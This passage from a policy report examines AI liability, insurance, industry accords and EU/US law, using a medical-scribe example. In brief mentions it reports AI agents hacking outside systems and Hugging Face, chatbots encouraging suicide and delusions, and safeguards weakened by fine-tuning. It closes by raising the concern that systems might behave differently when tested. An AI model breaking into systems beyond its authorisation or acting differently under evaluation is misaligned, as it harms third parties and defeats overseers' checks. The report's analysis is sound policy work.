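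Another difference is that most American electricity companies in 1979 were local monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania how to run its plants more safely. State regulators also usually let these companies recover their costs from customers. Neither has been true of chemical companies or AI developers.

### What AI companies share through the Frontier Model Forum

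Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as an industry body for the safety of advanced AI. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on topics such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks they pose. It also helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

In 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models or their safeguards, attempts to misuse models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. Sharing is easiest when members have a common opponent, such as a criminal who tries the same trick on several chatbots. A company has less reason to tell its rivals about a mistake that would embarrass it or delay its next release.

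Trout thinks the Forum might be the beginning of an INPO for AI but is still very far from being one. It does not rate its members, affect what they pay for insurance or send engineers from one company to inspect another. It is closer to NASA's system for sharing reports of near misses in aviation, though it has no neutral public intermediary and does not promise reduced penalties to those who report.

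### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of checks on companies that train and deploy frontier models:

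1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

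The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new regulatory requirements or penalties, but it leaves open the possibility that the measures will one day become law.

Compared with the two older programmes, it looks like this:

| | Nuclear power | Responsible Care before certification | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
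| Who checks a company | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | The company itself | An internal team and an outside auditor |
| Who receives the results | INPO, other chief executives and the insurer | Mainly the company | The company's board |
| Formal cost of a poor result | Higher premiums | None | None |
| Who takes part | Every operator | The association's members | Six companies |
| Competition for customers | Very little in 1979 | Strong | Strong between the developers |

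Under the four layers, each company would mostly police itself, although Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Google's engineers would not inspect OpenAI, and OpenAI's auditor would report to OpenAI's board. Outside auditors are an improvement on the original Responsible Care, but rivals would never see the results, so they couldn't apply the kind of pressure that INPO relies on.

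The reports to the board could still matter. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as the government's response to a run of AI safety failures. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had people who could find the danger but no one who would make the executives act. An independent board committee might have done so, if it had received the warnings and been willing to delay a product.

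Defenders of the accord disagree about how much more the industry needs to do. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and he treated the matter as largely settled. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start, and defended it as something "the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

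Zuckerberg's defence also points to a weakness, because an agreement that every company can accept is unlikely to require much of the least careful one, and protection against misuse often depends on that company. As covered earlier, Gan objected that audits without a limit on speed would not slow the race. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign the agreement, and neither did any Chinese developer.

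The government's threat also seems weaker than it was in nuclear power. The accord gives no agency the power to stop a company that fails an audit. A White House meeting with AI companies in August 2026 had already produced another voluntary framework (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions a plan for a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Such a board could strengthen the accord if it saw the auditors' findings and could punish a company that ignored them.

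There is little public evidence of what the companies have done since September. In November the accounting firm EY published advice for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026). EY sells audits and risk advice, so its interest shows that the accord may create business for auditors, but not that any signatory has completed an audit or changed a model because of one. The auditors report to the companies' boards, so a signatory could do a great deal or almost nothing without the public finding out.

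### A joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave a clearer example of rivals working together. They announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

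They also announced that they would move their own systems to newer cryptographic standards, which lack the weaknesses, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Both are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

This is similar to coordinated disclosure in software. It is also a weakest-link problem, because the secret is only as safe as the less careful of the two companies keeps it. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to want the other to keep quiet. Neither had to slow down its main business or share its research with the other, so they probably gave up little by cooperating, compared with what they would give up by agreeing to delay new models.

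However, Johnson (2026) called the disclosure "messy and confusing" in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Three days earlier, the government had urged a faster move to the new standards, but nobody had identified the affected algorithms, so rumours spread online that banks and much of the internet might be only days or weeks from being vulnerable. OpenAI and Anthropic responded that there was no immediate threat to the public.

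The two companies also argued against restricting American companies' research on cryptography, because foreign laboratories could make the same discoveries. They may well be right, but their argument shows that rivals who cooperate on safety can also defend a common commercial interest. In the statement, both companies promise tighter security, but they make no arrangement to check each other's. The statement is therefore good evidence that two competitors can coordinate in a crisis, but much weaker evidence that they would monitor each other in ordinary times.

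### When insurance makes a firm more careful

Insurance could add what the accord lacks, an outsider that loses money if a company is careless. But it can also create moral hazard.

In the testing example from the section on liability, $3 million of basic testing reduces the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 4%. An uninsured firm that would have to pay for the accident saves an average of $6 million by testing. If it buys full insurance at a fixed price, it saves nothing and skips the tests. An insurer can restore the incentive in two ways:

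- It can leave part of the loss with the firm. Testing is then worthwhile if the firm has to pay more than the first $50 million itself, since 6% of $50 million is $3 million.
- It can check whether the firm has tested, and charge $6 million less if it has.

The discount gives even a firm with only $20 million a reason to run the tests, which it would otherwise skip because it couldn't pay for most of the damage. But such a firm may not buy insurance unless the law requires it.

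Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, collected examples of insurance both reducing and encouraging carelessness. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount became 30% safer. Insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to reduce accidents on balance, but insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes made companies more careless.

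Insurers generally make more effort when they have a few large customers than thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. An insurer that covers disasters also has to study the risk in advance, because it can't afford to wait for several disasters and then adjust its prices.

Liability insurers can reduce their costs without preventing any harm. Some cyber insurers, for example, hire lawyers who help a company hide damaging information after an attack. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better with clear and strict liability, which leaves less to argue about over who was at fault. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer for the whole industry might oppose better safety practices, because courts could then expect all its customers to adopt them.

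### The case for a mutual insurer

Trout examined whether leading AI companies could pay for a $20 billion disaster, roughly the most that private insurers might cover. In 2025 the largest, such as Google and Microsoft, clearly could, while many start-ups could not. But Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the main reason for carelessness about disasters. Competition, a shared reputation and overconfidence seemed more important. Trout suggested that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would probably run OpenAI and xAI in much the same way even if each company had to keep $20 billion in cash.

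The proposed law would require a few frontier developers each to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified disasters. The policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Developers could not satisfy the law by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, because that would bring in no outside judgment.

Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell so much cover for such an unfamiliar risk. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL. If they didn't, the government could require insurers to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

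A mutual could also pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone. In the earlier five-firm example, each firm did 1 unit of safety work, although 5 units each would have been best for the group. A mutual covering all five firms' losses would count the gains to all of them, so it would have reason to fund 5 units at each firm. It could borrow engineers from its members, as INPO does, and give each developer a vote on how the others should behave.

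The mutual would count only losses its members had to pay for, so it would still do too little to protect the public if courts left victims to bear some of the harm. Members might also vote for low premiums and lax inspections. Trout would guard against this by requiring a high financial-strength rating, but rating agencies have no record of AI disasters to work from either. No insurer could pay claims after a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation, although work on preventing smaller disasters might also make such a catastrophe less likely.

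Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical, because cyber insurers have struggled to tell which companies are careful. Trout replies that an insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, as many cyber insurers do if a customer relies on passwords alone. Even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's operations would make the developer pay something for the danger before an accident. Such a premium would discourage some risky activity but wouldn't reward a developer for being more careful than a rival of the same size.

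The nuclear record only partly supports the plan. American operators already had liability insurance from a specialised company before Three Mile Island, and the accident happened anyway. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better than insurers with outside shareholders. But INPO, stricter regulation and the shock of the accident all came at about the same time as NEIL, so it is hard to know how much difference mutual ownership made.

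### Insurers begin to exclude AI

For now, many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. Most older business policies do not mention AI, so they may unintentionally cover harm it causes. Trout reports that insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI failures seen by 2025, such as chatbots giving customers false information. Those policies almost certainly already excluded war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

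Insurers have started to seek exclusions for AI risks. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Berkley had drafted an exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI by the customer.

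Exclusions reduce one kind of moral hazard, since a company without insurance has more to lose from an accident. But they also leave small companies unable to pay large claims, and they remove the insurer that might have demanded better testing. If a clinic's AI scribe records the wrong drug, the clinic's general policy may no longer cover the injury, and the scribe's maker may be uninsured too.

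Some of this cover may return in a more useful form. Munich Re, Chubb and start-ups such as Armilla and Trout's employer have begun selling insurance specifically for AI. An insurer that sells a separate AI policy has to decide what to ask about the model, and can charge a careful customer less. So far these policies cover only small and medium-sized accidents with AI products, where customers already give companies some reason to be careful. Disasters that mainly hurt outsiders remain largely uninsured.

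## Who answers for harm from AI systems today

Suppose an AI scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a patient's record, and the doctor signs the note without noticing. A year later another doctor relies on the record and prescribes penicillin. The patient survives but has 200,000 dollars or euros in medical bills and lost earnings.

In the European Union, rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 should let the patient claim against the scribe's maker without proving carelessness. In the United States, liability depends on state law, and few courts have ruled on AI.

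| Who | European Union, under the new rules | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and clinic | Usually liable only if careless, under national law | Usually liable only if careless |
| Scribe maker | Strictly liable if the scribe was defective | Liable if careless, or if a court treats the scribe as a defective product |
| Firm that fine-tuned the model | Strictly liable if its version was defective and made the scribe defective | Unsettled; probably similar to the upstream developer |
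| Upstream developer | Strictly liable if its model was defective and made the scribe defective | Usually liable only if its model was defective or it helped build the model into the scribe |
| Volunteer who shared free software | Not liable under the new rules | Rarely worth suing |

### When software is a product

The European Parliament and Council's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and defines software as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive that left the status of software unclear. According to the new directive's preamble, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, and software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud.

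A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning that its notes may contain errors would not by itself make an unsafe AI scribe acceptable. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

The scribe's maker might still argue that a wrong note is only bad information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who had followed harmful health advice, because the error was in the article's content and not in the physical newspaper. The maker's argument seems weak for a scribe, which doctors buy to produce accurate records. It might be stronger for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

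The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover financial loss alone, invasions of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The new rules would not change that. They would cover the patient's medical bills and lost earnings, because these follow from an injury, but not the clinic's lost business.

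### Which firms the patient can claim against

The scribe's maker is liable for the whole product, including any faulty component it built in. The upstream developer is also liable if its model was defective and made the scribe defective. The developer is not liable if it can prove that the defect came from the scribe's design, for example because the scribe's maker used the system prompt to instruct the model to leave out old conditions.

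Fine-tuning is harder to classify. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then puts it on the market, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Unless other safety rules define "substantial", the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee, and create or increase a danger. Ordinary medical fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards without meeting this test, because a developer that invites customers to fine-tune its model has presumably foreseen such fine-tuning.

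Where the fine-tuning happens can also affect liability. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within its control, which includes changes it authorised. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own platform may therefore be liable for more of their mistakes than one whose customers download the model and fine-tune it elsewhere. If so, the law slightly discourages developers from hosting fine-tuning, even though hosting lets them inspect the result.

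A hospital that builds an AI scribe for its own use may count as its manufacturer, but a clinic that buys one does not. If the doctor fails to check the note, the manufacturer still owes the patient the same amount, although national law may let the manufacturer recover part of it from the clinic.

The patient can collect the full €200,000 from any of the liable manufacturers, which then divide the bill among themselves. None of them can limit by contract what it owes the patient. A small software firm can, however, get its business customer to agree not to reclaim any of the money from it. This protects start-ups, but a firm with such an agreement has less to lose from a faulty component, unless the patient sues it directly.

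### Proving that the scribe was at fault

The patient must still prove that the scribe was defective, that the harm occurred and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the patient has a plausible case, the court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
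- If a defect typically causes that kind of harm, the court presumes that it did so here.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its role in the injury, is likely.

The patient can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the AI works. A company can rebut any of these presumptions, but one that skipped its tests will have less evidence to offer. The new rules therefore reveal some hidden safety work, but only after someone is hurt and sues.

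A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, since developers often can't explain why a model made a particular mistake. But the company's own ignorance isn't enough, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge available.

### Free software and open-weight models

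The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the scribe's maker builds such software into its product, the maker, not the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for any defect. The Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach.

It is less clear how the exemption applies to open-weight models. A university that publishes a model for research would probably qualify. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service might not, because the directive covers products that businesses supply for free. The preamble also describes free software as software that anyone may use, modify and redistribute, but some open-weight licences restrict these rights.

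Where the exemption applies, the scribe's maker cannot share the damages with anyone upstream. It therefore has a strong reason to test the model, but it may not be able to find flaws left over from training.

### Late laws and old products

EU countries must write the directive into their own law by 9 December. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament adopted its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

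Austria will probably be late to adopt the new product liability rules. As of 4 December, its government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Januschewsky, who builds software with an AI coding tool and is about to release an app, thinks the new rules matter more to small software businesses than the EU's AI Act does.

Delay matters because a private person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a company. An Austrian patient would have to rely on existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible, or try to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

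Some differences will remain even after every country has acted. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not let manufacturers argue in their defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will allow this for most products. An undiscoverable defect in an AI scribe could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A scribe first sold in 2025 stays under the old directive unless somebody substantially modifies the scribe. An update can count as a substantial modification, so a scribe that switches to a very different model might come under the new rules.

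### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act requires companies to take precautions before anyone is hurt, but gives victims no right to compensation. In June 2026 the EU gave final approval to changes that simplified it, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The changes delayed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants:

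| Who | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and give downstream firms the information they need | Since August 2025; the European Commission can fine providers since August 2026 |
| Provider of one of the most capable general-purpose models | Also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | Same dates |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test the system, make it keep logs and allow human oversight | December 2027, or August 2028 if the AI is part of a product such as a lift or toy |
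| Organisation that uses a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign trained staff to oversee it | Same dates as for high-risk providers |

A scribe that only transcribes and summarises may not count as high-risk under the Act. If it doesn't, the upstream developer has substantial duties under the Act and the scribe's maker has few. The opposite arrangement backfires in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

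EU rules may leave nobody with a duty to retest a model after fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary medical fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. The threat of liability may then be the only legal reason to retest the model.

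The two laws are also linked, because if a high-risk system breaks the Act's safety rules, an injured person can use the breach to establish a presumption that the product was defective. The delay to these rules therefore postpones some help for victims as well as some compliance work for companies.

### The proposal the EU withdrew

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to win cases based on carelessness. These included cases against organisations that use AI and cases about discrimination, which product liability does not cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law, so a patient who wants to sue the clinic must rely on ordinary national rules of proof.

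The decision is still controversial. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new AI liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules.

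Van Sparrentak's comparison fits the Product Liability Directive better, since the directive already treats AI much like a phone charger. But Kokalari's answer does not address compensation. Someone who loses a job because a careless employer relied on a biased AI system may have a claim under other laws, but neither the AI Act nor the new product liability rules would entitle them to compensation for the loss.

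### The same patient in the United States

An American patient harmed by an AI system's error would probably sue the doctor and the clinic first, since their negligence is the most familiar kind of case. But a court may ask whether they could have foreseen the error. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that responsibility for a machine's failure generally depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions were taken against them.

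To sue the scribe's maker under product liability law, the patient would first have to persuade a court that software is a product. Even then, the patient might have to show that a safer design was practical, with fewer of the presumptions available in Europe. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that under influential guidance from 1998, judges should weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, so strict liability can resemble negligence.

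The most important ruling so far came in a lawsuit over Character.AI, a chatbot service that lets users talk to fictional personalities. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with its characters. Garcia sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution.

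The claim against Google is the most relevant to supply chains. Character.AI's founders had developed its underlying technology while working at Google, which licensed that technology and rehired them in 2024. Google replied that it had not designed or managed the app. The judge still allowed a claim against Google as a component maker to proceed, because Garcia alleged that it had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

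This distinguishes Google's alleged role from that of DuPont, which sold a polymer to the maker of jaw implants but did not help design them. An upstream developer that sells its model to thousands of customers on standard terms looks more like DuPont, but it would look more like Google if its engineers helped a scribe maker adapt the model. If courts follow this reasoning, developers could become less willing to give customers close technical help, even when that help would make the product safer.

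Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and several similar ones in January 2026, but did not disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google was responsible, and a preliminary ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts. The case makes it harder for AI companies to assume that judges will dismiss such claims early, but it doesn't establish that the companies would lose.

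### A company that could not pay

Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of a little over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court still has to approve the sale.

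If ten families each won $10 million from a company in this position, the sale price would cover less than a third of what it owed them, even with no other creditors. In practice, injury claims often rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. An American bankruptcy court can also sell a company's assets free of most earlier claims, so the service may continue under a new owner that owes the earlier victims nothing.

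A company worth so little can't pay large legal claims, so it has less reason to be careful. Its inability to pay is also why a victim would want to sue a rich supplier as well. This doesn't show that having little to lose made Character.AI careless, or that lawsuits caused its bankruptcy.

Character.AI's assets include users' conversations, and 42 state attorneys general objected to selling them, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company says that user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. A failed company's records may therefore be private information, a source of money for creditors and evidence for future victims at the same time.

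### Suits by the states

State governments can sue even when individual victims would struggle to. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

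A state that accuses a company of misleading the public usually doesn't have to trace each injury to a particular conversation. This helps with the hard-to-trace harms that Shavell thought liability handled badly. But penalties often go to the state instead of the victims.

These suits, like many of the private suits against OpenAI, will reveal little about how to divide responsibility along a supply chain, because OpenAI both trains the model and runs the chatbot. The allergy case would be much harder, since each firm could blame another.

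### State statutes and federal proposals

Several states have changed the rules for particular kinds of harm:

- **California** no longer lets a company that developed, modified or used an AI system defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that somebody else was at fault.
- Under another California law, people injured by certain violations can sue the operators of companion chatbots for at least $1,000 per violation. The duties fall on the firm that offers the chatbot, not on a separate supplier of the model.
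- **Colorado** has a 2026 law on automated decisions that divides fault between developers and the firms that deploy their systems, according to how much each contributed. It applies to certain discrimination claims.
- California fines large frontier developers that break its safety and transparency rules, and **New York** will do so from January 2027. Neither law gives an injured patient a new right to sue for such a violation.

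Colorado's approach is fair if courts can see what each firm did. But if it makes each firm liable only for its own share of the damages, a victim may not recover the share a bankrupt firm owes.

Congress has not passed a general law on AI liability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals for regulating frontier developers. Of these, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, has the clearest liability rule. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule would suit a case where an AI agent hacks a hospital's computers, since the hospital may have no contract with anyone in the supply chain. It is less clear whether omitting an allergy from a patient's note would count as an "action".

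Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Neither bill would override stronger state laws. An older bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would do more for a patient harmed by AI, because it would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue the developer or a firm that had substantially modified the system.

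Some developers now accept that they need a liability rule. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. OpenAI would presumably prefer a framework with known limits to unpredictable jury verdicts.

Hyperdimensional instead proposes contracts, negotiated by AI systems, that set how a developer and its business customer share each risk. Developers that took part would be immune from ordinary lawsuits. A florist might get a generous indemnity and a hospital much less protection. The contracts could provide compensation for outsiders such as patients, but outsiders would not take part in the negotiation, so lawmakers would have to set minimum terms. The proposal also leaves out catastrophes, on the grounds that managers tend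 to ignore extreme risks even when they are liable for them.

### Should the developer or the user pay?

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, use a mathematical model to study who should pay when an expert, such as a doctor, relies on a false AI answer. The developer can invest in accuracy, which the doctor cannot observe, and the doctor can spend effort checking the answer. Whoever has to pay has more reason to prevent harm, the doctor by checking and the developer by improving accuracy.

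Suppose a treatment benefits the doctor by 1 but harms one patient in five by 20. An AI system is reliable 80% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. If it recommends the treatment, the chance of harm falls from 20% to 2.7%, and the expected harm is 0.54. By giving up 0.1, the doctor can find out whether the answer was a guess, and would withhold the treatment if it was.

| Who pays for harm | Doctor's average gain without checking | With checking |
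|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Developer | 1 | 0.76 |

The doctor therefore checks only when liable. Checking is worthwhile for society too, because it prevents more harm than it costs. A doctor who cared enough about patients or their own reputation might check even when not liable.

If the system is instead reliable 98% of the time, the expected harm after a recommendation is only 0.05, so checking costs more than it could save. Making the developer pay for harm is then better, because it gives the developer a reason to improve accuracy further and no useful checking is lost. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves, and that users should be liable only if this leads them to do checking that is needed.

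Improvements by one party can also make the other less careful. Doctors may stop checking a more accurate system while checking is still worthwhile, and developers may have less incentive to prevent errors when doctors get better at catching them. One compromise is to make the developer liable unless the doctor failed to check, but a court would have to tell whether the doctor had checked or had only clicked a button.

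A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over what its AI produces. In the model, such a promise can make customers more willing to use a system whose quality they can't observe, because the developer will lose money if the system is bad.

### What the records can prove

All of these rules depend on evidence. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) considers an AI system that acts as a doctor instead of assisting one, and argues that the right liability rule depends on the medical record a court can use. That record includes the information the AI received, its warnings and prescriptions, and what happened to the patient.

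Suppose an AI doctor prescribes blood thinners and the patient has a stroke. The dose may have been wrong, the patient may have stopped taking the pills, or the disease may simply have progressed. If the record shows which of these caused the stroke, a court can make the developer pay only for the AI's errors, which gives the developer the right incentive. Otherwise, making the developer pay also insures the patient against the consequences of skipping the pills. In that case, Chan finds, the best rule might be anything from strict liability to no liability, depending on what the record contains.

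AI developers often design the system's records too, so they could make those records good at documenting patients' mistakes and bad at documenting the system's own. Developers' control over the records makes the EU's disclosure rules more valuable, but a court can't order a company to hand over information its product never collected. Rules that require suitable logs in advance would help, but the EU has just postponed them for high-risk systems.

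### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

Even with good evidence, people still have to decide who is to blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four imaginary cases, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a harmful weight-loss plan. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself, then divided it again after learning that an AI system can't legally be at fault.

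About a third of the participants initially put some of the blame on the AI. When they could no longer do so, they often shifted some of its share to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

Small shifts in blame can greatly change how much a victim recovers. If a victim with a $100,000 loss is 1% at fault, most American states would reduce the compensation to $99,000, but a few would award nothing. If each defendant pays only its own share, shifting blame to a user with no money can also leave part of the loss uncompensated.

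In the final stage, participants learned how their percentages would affect the money. Few then changed them enough to move a party across one of these legal thresholds, and those who did gave reasons other than the money. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for people and companies that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. They do not expect many jurors to distort their findings to avoid this result.

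The participants answered alone, online, after reading short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate together. The study also treated the developer and the deployer as one company, on the grounds that they can divide the cost by contract. That works if both can pay, but if the scribe's maker is bankrupt, a contract that assigns it all the liability doesn't help the patient, who still has to persuade a court that the upstream developer was at fault.

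## Where AI differs from aircraft, medicines and ordinary software

People who propose rules for AI often point to an industry where similar rules seem to have worked. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A regime, such as approval before sale, reduced harm in another industry.
2. It did so because certain conditions held there.
3. Those conditions also hold for AI.
4. The regime would therefore reduce harm from AI.

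The history of older industries only partly supports the argument's first two steps, since nobody knows how much of aviation's safety record comes from certification. Even if both steps are right, the argument fails if the third is wrong. Eight conditions seem to matter most. Two of them, that victims can trace the harm and that firms can pay for it, also appear in Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation. An AI medical scribe meets more of the eight conditions than the general-purpose model inside it does.

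### A defined use

A drug company has to name the disease its drug treats. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that it describes as "built to handle everything", and no trial could cover every task. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that a general-purpose model can be dangerous because of its abilities, whatever its intended use.

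But a regulator doesn't have to test every use. It could approve an AI scribe for writing notes, and test the underlying model only for a short list of severe dangers. Developers already test for such dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI didn't need to know how customers planned to use the model to find this out.

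However, such tests show only what the testers managed to get the model to do, so a low score could mean that they did not try hard enough. The tests also don't show whether an AI medical scribe will record an allergy that the patient doesn't have.

### A design that stays fixed after testing

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but an AI product combines a model with instructions, tools and filters, any of which the developer can change. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic's two products are the same model, except that Fable has classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous content. A regulator that examined only the model would learn little about how the two products differ.

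Changes can come quickly. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic published the system card, which reports on abilities and safety, for the previous versions. Two days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) noted in its changelog that the earlier text had described the initial version of some safeguards. OpenAI added dots, which are always on, to GPT-6 Astra's system card 26 days after releasing the model.

A regulator could approve one version of an AI model and require new tests after certain changes, as the FAA does when it amends an aircraft's certificate. This can fail when an important change looks minor, as happened with the 737 MAX. Cao and colleagues found that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so this mistake is easier to make with AI.

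### The same behaviour in tests and in use

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. The cars' pollution controls worked properly during the test but not on the road. Researchers had found the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

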